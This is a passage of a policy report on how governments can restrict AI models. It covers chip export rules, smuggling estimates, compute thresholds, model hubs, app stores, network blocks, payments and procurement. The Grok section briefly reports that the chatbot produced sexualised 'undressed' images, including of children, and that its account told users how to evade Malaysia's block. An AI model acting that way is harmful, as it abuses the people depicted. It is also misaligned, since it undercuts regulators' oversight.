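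"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s, or about 300 chips like the MI355X.

On the estimates above, training K3 on 300 chips would take about two years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. But the same chips could serve K3 to about 7,200 people at once. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training but a mild one to inference, although BIS says the rule targets both.

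Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or cut those customers off. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also thinks Chinese laboratories may train at home and do more of their inference overseas.

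The rule requires a licence for supplying a physical chip or changing its use, so AIAIAI.FYI overstates it by saying that it treats remote access as an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), finds that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without overturning it. The rule therefore has a stronger legal basis than the June letter about Fable 5, which depended on the idea that a customer's question to a chatbot could be an export. Still, Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past data-centre deals contestable.

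Outside the United States, BIS's leverage depends on data centres wanting more American chips. BIS warns of "future export restrictions" for operators that ignore the February deadline. A company that plans to expand will take that warning seriously, but one that already has all the chips it wants has less reason to.

### Knowing the customer and finding the chip

The November rule requires data centres to look into who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that some form of identity check is necessary to enforce even the existing controls, and that without one the government can't know how China is using American compute. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of all foreign customers and report any who trained large models. It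 had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

A laboratory can evade identity checks by renting through a new company in a third country with a local director, and the cloud provider may check in good faith and find nothing wrong. The thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic blamed on Chinese developers suggest that some customers will make the effort to hide who they are. Large rentals are harder to disguise than chatbot accounts, though, because a contract for 5,000 chips involves lawyers, banks and months of planning.

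A location check can detect when a chip has left its declared site. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply to a server in Singapore takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

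Nvidia announced optional software of this kind in December 2025, and the Chip Security Act, a bill from May of that year, proposed making location checks compulsory for exported chips. The November rule relies on companies' own inquiries. Compulsory checks would make smuggling riskier, but only for chips that have the feature, and only if officials treated a chip that stops replying as missing. They would not show who was using a chip, so a server in Malaysia that a Chinese laboratory rented would still pass. The checks might also put off legitimate buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator cited American tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden functions.

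### Cutting off a company at home

A government would have to use domestic law against an internally deployed model. It could license data centres above a certain size, or meter and cap the chip-hours each developer uses. No American law now in force does either, though the SAFE AI Act draft would let the regulator limit inputs such as compute.

Metering would require little new technology, since cloud companies already measure usage for billing. Some developers also depend heavily on those companies. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the company rents much of its capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In an emergency, a government could order those providers to cut Anthropic off even if Anthropic refused to act.

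Ordering a cloud company to shut down a developer's internal model would be a crude measure. The company can see that a customer's chips are busy but usually can't tell an internal research agent from the public version of Claude, so it might have to shut down both. The government could avoid this by requiring developers to run internal models on separate, labelled machines. Google and Meta own most of their data centres, so there is no outside cloud company to order.

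### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. This implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy.

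Trade records also suggest that restricted chips are being smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, since customs figures from two countries often disagree. SemiAnalysis estimates the total smuggled at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 with its cooling, that would be equivalent to around a million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range.

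The biggest criminal case so far concerns servers from the American company Supermicro. According to Fortune (2026), federal prosecutors announced the arrest of its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, in March 2026. They accuse him of organising a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reported that officials suspected a company behind Thailand's national AI programme of helping, and that Alibaba was one of several final customers. One of the smaller attempts that police disrupted involved 50 chips.

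Even a very successful crackdown might leave enough chips for a frontier laboratory. The 10,000 modern chips in the K3 estimate equal about 25,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Epoch AI's middle figure. If officials had stopped nine out of ten smuggled chips, the remaining 66,000 H100-equivalents would still have been enough for two such training runs at once. The crackdown would still have hurt, because a laboratory also needs chips for experiments and customers, and the remaining chips would not all have gone to one company. But smugglers don't have to succeed often for one strong model to appear. Moonshot trained K3 on potentially smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* (2026).

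### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, alleged that Megaspeed made the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China. Tom's Hardware separately reported that American officials had noticed the company was importing more chips than its known data centres could hold.

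Compute appeals to regulators because anyone can spot that sort of mismatch by comparing a count of chips with the size of a building. Acting on the mismatch took more than two years. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that a blacklisting then stalled for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to go ahead.

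In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after leaks revealed that he had had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Days later, BIS issued the remote-access rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reported that BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November. BIS also listed six other companies in Southeast Asia.

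Even then, BIS cited only a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The listing limits what Megaspeed can buy but does not disable the chips it already has. If Megaspeed kept its chips in Southeast Asia and only rented them to Chinese customers, that may have been legal at the time.

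The delay arose mainly because the government was divided over whether to stop the sales. Technology had little to do with it, since officials had the import figures. Any state that relies on chip controls will face similar pressure, because the companies it has to restrict are among its richest.

### Chinese-made chips

China has a strong reason to make its own chips, but so far it makes few good ones. The Institute for Progress estimates, in figures cited by the Hudson Institute, that Huawei's output in 2026 will equal between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch AI researchers blame both American controls on chipmaking equipment and unstable, poorly documented software. DeepSeek tried to train on Chinese chips and had to go back to Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware.

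So few chips limit training much more than inference. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips ran K3 at the rate estimated above, they could serve between 1.5 and 3.8 million people at once. China could keep today's published models widely available without smuggled chips.

It is uncertain how long the gap will last. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and an end to H200 sales, would raise the American lead in computing power from 6 times China's total to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the lead could grow to 17 times if Chinese factories struggle, or shrink to 5 times if they do well. Huang and others argue that tighter controls give China more reason to develop its own industry. They may be right, but Beijing is already pursuing self-reliance even though American companies are allowed to sell H200s to China, so looser controls would not necessarily end that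 effort.

### Training across many sites

A developer normally trains a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results every few seconds. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, in which separate groups of chips train for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. In a test on small models, it cut communication about 500-fold. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100 chips spread over five countries.

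INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 300 times fewer than the estimate for K3, so it is not evidence that anyone can train a frontier model this way. A more realistic worry is that a developer could divide its work among a few medium-sized data centres. Someone who rented just under 300 modern chips from each of ten unconnected companies could, in principle, finish K3's estimated training in about ten weeks.

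BIS has partly foreseen this by applying the limit to "linked data centers" taken together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. BIS could argue that a shared training run links the sites. But each cloud company would see only its own part of the job, and the licence requirement depends on what the company knows. Requiring cloud companies to report large customers to one office would help, because that office could add up each customer's use across companies.

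### How fast a fixed limit weakens

Even a perfectly enforced limit on compute becomes less effective as AI gets cheaper to run. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it has been falling about 13-fold a year.

If the whole fall comes from needing fewer chip-hours, a limit of 300 chips would allow as much after one year as 3,900 chips allow now, and as much after two years as 50,700. A fixed limit would become half as strict about every three months. To keep it as strict as it is now, officials would have to cut it to 23 chips after one year and to fewer than two after two years.

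The assumption is too strong, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or competition cuts profits. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tried to separate these causes and found that prices had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, of which better algorithms accounted for about threefold. BIS sets its limit in processing performance rather than dollars or chips, so only the better algorithms weaken it. At threefold a year, 300 chips would do the work of 900 after one year and 2,700 after two, and the work possible under the limit would double about every seven and a half months. Both estimates are for inference, but an earlier Epoch AI study of training found a similar pace, with the compute needed for a given performance halving about every eight months.

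The fall in cost also slows over time. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, so some of the early drop may come from shrinking profit margins rather than savings in compute. If much of it does come from savings in compute, a compute limit weakens fastest for the newest abilities, which are the ones most likely to worry officials.

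The supply of chips keeps growing, which gives sellers more places to lose track of one. Epoch AI reported in October that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months.

### Why large clusters still matter

Defenders of compute controls can fairly reply that better algorithms help everyone, including the companies with the most chips. If a method lets a small laboratory do with 300 chips what used to take 900, a company with 100,000 chips can use it to build something even better. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats growing compute as the key to AI progress, and developers spend as if they agree. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, less than a twentieth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026.

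A fixed compute limit therefore can't stop an old ability from becoming common, but it can keep the companies below the limit behind the frontier. That delay helps defenders for the same reason the open-weight lag does.

A state that wanted to run a million K3 agents today would still need around 42,000 chips, which would be hard to hide or buy quietly. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, it could do the same work with 14,000, still enough to fill a large data centre. At the 13-fold rate it would need only about 3,200, which a mid-sized cloud company could supply. A regulator that sets a limit in chips or operations should therefore review it at least once a year, and test what a model can do at the limit before deciding whether it is still low enough.

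## Model hubs, app stores, network blocks and buyers

Most compute controls can't stop a criminal who has one server full of chips, but few people own such a server. Most users get a model from a hub, a cloud company or an app store, reach it through an internet provider and pay for it by card. Many use whatever their employer has bought. A state can give orders to these companies even when the developer is abroad and ignores the state's orders.

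### Model hubs

Hugging Face is an American company with a large office in Paris, so it has to heed both the US government and the EU. The EU's Digital Services Act treats a hub as a hosting service. Article 6 protects a host from liability for an illegal file it doesn't know about, as long as it removes the file promptly once it finds out. Article 16 lets anyone report a file. Article 9 requires a host that receives a removal order from a national court or authority to report what it did in response. Article 8 rules out any general duty to check everything users upload.

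The Digital Services Act defines illegal content as information that breaks some other EU or national law, so it doesn't make any file illegal by itself. A model trained to produce child abuse images qualifies wherever such models are a crime, but Kimi K3 doesn't qualify just because it can help with hacking. If the European Commission required a developer to withdraw a model under Article 93 of the AI Act, officials could argue that a hub still hosting the file was breaking EU law. Nobody has tested that argument, and the measure would bind only the developer.

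The AI Act adds little to the rules on hubs. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) tried to fit hubs into each of the Act's roles. A "distributor" supplies AI systems, whereas hubs mostly supply models. Calling a hub a "provider" would give it duties it can't perform, such as documenting the training of models it didn't train. The rules for component suppliers apply to high-risk systems and may not cover a platform that only passes a component on. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run model catalogues, supported the research, but the problem can be seen in the Act's wording.

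Hubs remove some models under their own rules. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously racist section of 4chan. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models made to imitate real people after card processors pressured it. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

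No government is publicly known to have ordered a hub to take down a general-purpose model, but China has blocked all of Hugging Face since 2023. Chinese programmers instead use an unofficial mirror of the site or ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba. If the United States ordered Hugging Face to remove a Chinese model, users could usually still download it from ModelScope, because Chinese developers usually post their weights there too.

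A hub that received such an order would also have to find the derivatives. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, so it could list the labelled derivatives of K3 in minutes. Unlabelled derivatives would take much longer to find, and their uploaders are the most likely to be hiding something.

### Cloud catalogues

Large cloud companies run published models for their customers, who send requests and pay for the answers. In late 2025, Meyers and colleagues counted over 130 models in Google's catalogue and over 1,700 in Microsoft's. Because K3 needs eight high-end chips, a small business will probably use it through a cloud service or not at all.

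If a state ordered cloud providers to drop K3 from their catalogues, a customer could still rent the chips and load the weights itself. At $3 an hour per chip, eight chips cost about $17,000 a month. That price would put off a small shop with a customer-service bot, but not a large company or a well-funded criminal group. Identity checks like those in the November chip rule (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*) wouldn't help, because a provider can know who a customer is without knowing which model the customer is running.

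MacCarthy proposes making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the US market for every model, open or closed. This would work best on the model catalogues run by big cloud providers, because those companies would almost certainly comply.

Removing a model from the catalogues would also take away the safest way to use it. In January 2025 Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its catalogue, although it forbids its own employees to use DeepSeek's app. The app sends users' data to China, while the copy on Microsoft's servers does not. Officials worried about data should therefore want people to use the cloud copy, but those worried about hidden flaws in the weights, or about what the model can do, have a reason to remove both the app and the cloud copy.

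### App stores and the TikTok law

The United States tried using app stores to restrict TikTok, ByteDance's video app. A law of April 2024 gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. If it did not, app stores could no longer distribute or update the app in the United States, and other companies could no longer host it there. Companies that broke these rules faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each user they helped to keep access, or about $850 billion if all of TikTok's roughly 170 million American users counted. The users themselves faced no penalty and could legally keep the app on their phones.

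- 17 January 2025: the Supreme Court upheld the law.
- 18 January: TikTok shut itself off in the United States late in the evening, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores.
- 19 January: the law took effect. TikTok came back around midday, after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement.
- 20 January: Trump, now president, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days.
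- 13 February: Apple and Google restored the app after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.
- 22 January 2026: ByteDance completed a deal that moved the American business to a new company, in which it kept just under 20%.

TikTok's service was off for about half a day, but the app was missing from the stores for 26 days, so the effect of store removal can be seen separately. In early February CNBC reported, citing figures from the network company Cloudflare, that TikTok's American traffic had returned to nearly 90% of its earlier level. Existing users still had the app, and Android users could soon install it from TikTok's website. Store removal mainly stops new users from joining. It affects existing users more slowly, as they change phones or need an update.

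TikTok's suppliers obeyed the law at first because the possible penalty was far larger than what they earned from the app. But only the attorney general could enforce it. The law allowed one 90-day extension if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced. Trump never did so, but he issued five orders that together suspended enforcement for a year, and the attorney general told the companies that the government was giving up its claims against them.

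The law stopped working as a way to remove an app within a day of taking effect, although the threat of removal may still have helped bring about the sale. A legislature that wants such a law to survive a change of president would have to let someone besides the president enforce it.

Apple has already removed one AI app, the homework helper Gauth, along with TikTok, because the TikTok law covers every app ByteDance operates. The law would be harder to use against DeepSeek or Moonshot. The president can add another company's app only if its users can share content that other users see, and a chatbot mostly shows its answers to the person who asked. The law also covers applications and doesn't mention files of model weights.

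China's regulators have had more lasting results with app stores. In the summer of 2023, shortly before new rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed more than 100 apps offering ChatGPT-like services from its Chinese store. Apple can hardly refuse the Chinese government, because it makes and sells so many phones there. It was under much less pressure in Germany, where it left DeepSeek's app up after the Berlin commissioner's complaint.

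### The Grok blocks

A state can also order internet providers to block a service. The simplest method uses the domain name system, or DNS. When someone opens a website, their device gets the site's numerical address from a DNS server, and the provider can make its server return no address or a false one. A user can get round this in a minute or two by choosing another DNS server in the device's settings. Blocking the numerical address is harder to avoid, but can cut off unrelated websites that share it. A VPN, which sends traffic through a computer in another country, usually gets round both kinds of block.

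In January 2026 three governments in Southeast Asia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. Users had found that it would "undress" people in photographs, including children. Indonesia was the first country to block it, on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Malaysia's regulator, the MCMC, had already sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January, according to Marketech APAC's *Malaysia orders temporary restriction on Grok AI over content safeguard concerns*. In its replies, X relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The regulator thought this inadequate because it did not address the tool's design.

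| Country | Blocked | Restored | What X offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | A written commitment to stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter policies and a procedure for incidents |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Extra safety measures, which the regulator did not describe |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | An explanation and corrective steps |

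The Malaysian and Philippine dates come from Wong (2026), *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*, and ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block*. In Indonesia, the ministry restored access conditionally, and an official called X's commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) lists what X promised.

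These governments got a response from a foreign company within five days to three weeks, a better result than the fines against Clearview AI, which remain uncollected. It is uncertain how much the blocks contributed, because X tightened Grok's image tools worldwide on 9 and 14 January, while other governments were also threatening it. Ofcom, the British regulator, had opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The blocks probably sped up X's response, and they gave it a reason to meet the Malaysian regulator on 21 January.

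The blocks did not keep determined people out. The Guardian reported in mid-January that users in Indonesia and Malaysia could still reach Grok, and that Grok's account on X had posted that the Malaysian block was easy to bypass with a VPN or a DNS change. The state news agency Bernama reported that Malaysia's communications minister wanted to restrict only Grok and leave X running, which made blocking harder. Internet providers can block Grok's separate website, but inside X, requests to Grok travel over the same encrypted connections as ordinary posts, so providers can't easily block one without the other. Only X could turn off Grok for Malaysians without disrupting the rest of the platform.

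Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, says the governments acted quickly because they already had the laws and technical routines from blocking pornography and gambling sites. She also warns that separate national bans can push users towards workarounds and harmful content towards less regulated places.

Governments can also use the same routines to restrict political criticism. Two Indonesian groups that monitor online speech had recorded 127 restricted social media posts by 8 November 2026 and attributed 94 of them to requests from the communications ministry, according to a digest of the Indonesian press by anoni.net. Criticism of the president was one of the two most common subjects. The ministry said it could not confirm the figure and offered to compare records. In September the country's Constitutional Court ruled that the government must give notice before it cuts off access. That requirement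 would presumably apply to an emergency block on an AI service too, so the ministry could be slower to act than it was in January.

### Blocks that last for years

China has long kept foreign chatbots out, and it has the most elaborate filtering system in the world. Article 20 of its 2023 rules on generative AI tells the internet regulator to have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese law. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so users there have to get around both the government's blocks and the company's restrictions.

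Many scientists use ChatGPT in countries where they have no legal access to it. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and applied it to the abstracts of scientific preprints. By August 2023, about one preprint in eight showed signs of ChatGPT use, and the share was higher in countries without legal access, including China and Russia. The researchers also found more use where ChatGPT was restricted when they compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. The finding may not hold for the general public, because scientists who write in a second language have an unusually strong reason to use ChatGPT.

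The block probably works for most Chinese consumers, because good domestic chatbots are free and need no VPN. The users who get around it are skilled and motivated, so a network block is a poor defence against attackers, though it protects a local market fairly well.

At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked Italian users for four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for avoiding blocks rose. For many of these programmers, the ban was effective for only a few days.

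A block can put serious pressure on a company even if some people get around it. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X on 30 August 2024, after X had closed its local office and refused to obey orders about accounts. The court threatened to fine people 50,000 reais a day for using a VPN to reach X, and took money from the Brazilian accounts of X and of Starlink, another Musk company. X gave in, appointed a representative and paid its fines, and the court restored access on 8 October. By then, millions of Brazilians had moved to rival networks. An AI company that relies on subscriptions would be just as sensitive to losing customers who don't bother with a VPN.

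### Payments and the British court orders

Britain has a more formal version of these powers in the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Under section 144, Ofcom can ask a court for a service restriction order against companies that help an offending service to operate. The order could make card companies stop taking payments for the service or make advertisers withdraw. Under section 146, the court can order internet providers and app stores to impede access. To get this second order, Ofcom must normally show that a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm or would be unlikely to be enough, so it would usually try to cut off payments or advertising before blocking access.

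RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* lists these "business disruption measures" among Ofcom's powers, alongside recovering unpaid fines through the courts. Ofcom has been slow to use these measures. Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* reports that on 13 May 2026 Ofcom said it was preparing to apply for an order against a suicide forum it had fined £950,000, and that the forum's deadline to comply then passed without a public update. No court is publicly known to have made such an order against an AI service.

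The Act also does not cover every chatbot. Ofcom explained in January that it excludes chatbots that let people interact only with the chatbot itself, do not search several websites and do not produce pornography. The Act applied more easily to Grok because Grok publishes its images on X. In February the government promised to bring all chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

Cutting off payments hurts a hosted service that charges for access. Users can switch to cryptocurrency or buy through a reseller, but both take effort, and a business needs a proper invoice. A payment cutoff does nothing to a developer that gives its weights away, though it can still affect the hub that hosts them, as the Civitai case shows. Civitai also blocked all British users in July 2025 because it found the Online Safety Act too burdensome, so people who used it for harmless images lost access without any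 court order.

### Governments as buyers

A government can stop using a product without having jurisdiction over the developer. In early 2025 Australia, Taiwan and several American states, including Texas and New York, banned DeepSeek from government devices. Administrators can enforce such a ban with software that controls what employees install.

Congress enacted a narrower ban that December. Its text, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Pentagon 30 days to require the removal from its systems of AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek. Contractors may not use that AI on Pentagon contracts but may use it for other customers. For other Chinese developers, the Secretary of Defense only had to consider a ban. He can waive the rules for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical functions.

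The section covers "any artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed, so on a plain reading it includes weights on the Pentagon's own servers as well as the app. It does not mention models that other companies have built from those weights, but the Senate's draft for the following year would add such derivatives. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill and the Senate's armed services committee had passed another.

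Two other bills would cover the whole federal government. The No Adversarial AI Act would bar agencies from buying or running models from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, PYMNTS reported. The China FIREWALL Act would give the White House budget office 60 days to write the rules, according to Zhou. That act would also cover software built on Chinese models, so a software company using a cheap Chinese model would have to replace it, give up its federal customers, or maintain two versions of its product.

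A buyer can only stop its own use. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not drop its limits on military use. Anthropic kept the limits and went to court, and its other customers still had access to the models.

### Pressure on private buyers

Officials have also tried to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that one idea was to publicise possible backdoors and weak security in the models. A warning from the National Security Agency would have had a similar effect, since few security managers would want to justify ignoring it to their board. The shelved order on host liability might have discouraged use even more. It would have been close to a ban, because a cloud company can't guarantee the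 security of a model whose weights nobody fully understands.

Not all the official evidence supported a ban. On 23 July the British and American government testing institutes found that K3's hacking abilities were well below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Some of the pressure for a ban came from competitors. One source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. Restrictions on the use of Chinese models were still being negotiated separately in August, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

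Use of Chinese models does not seem to have fallen since governments banned DeepSeek from their devices in 2025. OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests to many models, reported with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025 that Chinese open models had grown from 1.2% of its weekly traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers around the world who like to compare prices, so the figures don't represent American business as a whole. But Cooper (2026), in *CNBC*, also described American companies as increasingly turning to Chinese models in July to save money.

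The bans may well have worked inside governments, where they apply, but there seem to be no published figures on use there. A good substitute would make it easier to persuade private buyers, and one may be coming. Reflection AI, an American start-up, published its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. Zhou reports that it has 501 billion weights and activates 23 billion of them at a time, which should make it fairly cheap to run.

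### Banks and other regulated companies

Regulators have more power over companies that need a licence to operate. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to keep a register of their outside technology suppliers. If a supplier that the EU has designated as critical doesn't deal with a serious risk, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of its service or end their contracts with it. The EU designated the first 19 suppliers in November 2025, including the big American cloud companies.

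A bank that runs downloaded weights on its own machines has no supplier to suspend. Its regulator can still examine the bank's risk controls and tell it to stop using the model, provided the regulator knows about it. A list of the models inside each product, which the House committees recommended for American companies, would also help the regulator find out.

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, companies and public bodies that use high-risk AI, for example to choose job applicants or assess loans, will have to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. July's amendments delayed most of the rules on high-risk AI until December 2027. The rules apply to particular uses, so an employer might have to stop screening applicants with a model while its programmers could keep using it to write code.

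### Making deployers pay

Liability can discourage the use of a model even if no order prohibits it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for that product.

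Suppose a German company builds a health app on a free Chinese model, and the model's defective advice injures a patient. The patient can sue the German company. The company might want to recover the damages from the model's developer, but the licence probably disclaims all liability, and a German judgment would be hard to enforce in China. An insurer that understood this would charge more to cover the app, or ask the company to use a model whose developer accepts some of the risk.

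Legal liability works only on businesses that have money and insurance. It doesn't require officials to decide in advance which models are dangerous, but it acts slowly, after someone has been harmed. It also does nothing about criminals who use the model, or about a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

### Matching the lever to the model

| Lever | What an order removes | Main legal support | Who gets round it, and how easily | Lawful use lost |
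|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | The official download page and labelled derivatives | Digital Services Act, if another law makes the file illegal | Anyone who has a copy or uses another hub; easily | Research, and software that fetches the model automatically |
| Cloud catalogue | Ready-to-use access without buying chips | No specific power in the US or EU; the US shelved a host-liability order | Customers who can rent chips and load the weights; easy for experts, but costly | Small businesses' use, and the option of keeping data out of China |
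| App store | New installations and updates | The TikTok law, for ByteDance's apps and some others | Existing users, website users and Android owners; very easily | Convenient access for ordinary phone users |
| Network block | Direct access from inside the country | Online Safety Act in Britain; communications laws in Indonesia and Malaysia | Anyone with a VPN, or often just another DNS server; easily | All ordinary use of the service, and sometimes of unrelated sites |
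| Payments | Subscriptions and advertising income | Online Safety Act in Britain | Users of resellers or cryptocurrency; with some effort | Paid use by honest customers |
| Government purchasing | Use on official systems and in covered contracts | Section 1532 in the US; governments' control of their own devices | Staff using private devices, or suppliers with renamed models; with some risk | Cheaper tools for agencies, unless they get a waiver |
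| Regulated sectors and liability | Use by companies with licences, assets or insurance | EU financial rules and the Product Liability Directive | Companies that don't know or don't admit what they run | Useful products that insurers won't cover |

These measures work best against a hosted foreign service, because its users have to reach the provider's servers every time they use it. If a state blocks the website, removes the app and stops card payments together, users have to get around all three, and the provider loses income for as long as the measures last. Suppose a service has 10 million users in a country and nine in ten give up. The million who remain may include every serious attacker, but the provider has lost most of its market there and has a strong reason to negotiate.

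Published weights need to be downloaded only once. After that, as Uko notes, companies can run the model on private infrastructure, without going through an internet provider or app store. Hubs and catalogues can still make the model harder to get, and rules for buyers can keep it out of government offices and large companies. Those rules are probably the most durable way to restrict published weights, because they apply to people who would rather obey than risk losing a contract or a licence.

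None of these measures directly affects an internal model, because its users can reach it without any of these companies. A government could threaten to stop buying the developer's public products unless the developer shut the internal model down. The threat might sway a company with large federal contracts, but the government would first have to know the model existed.
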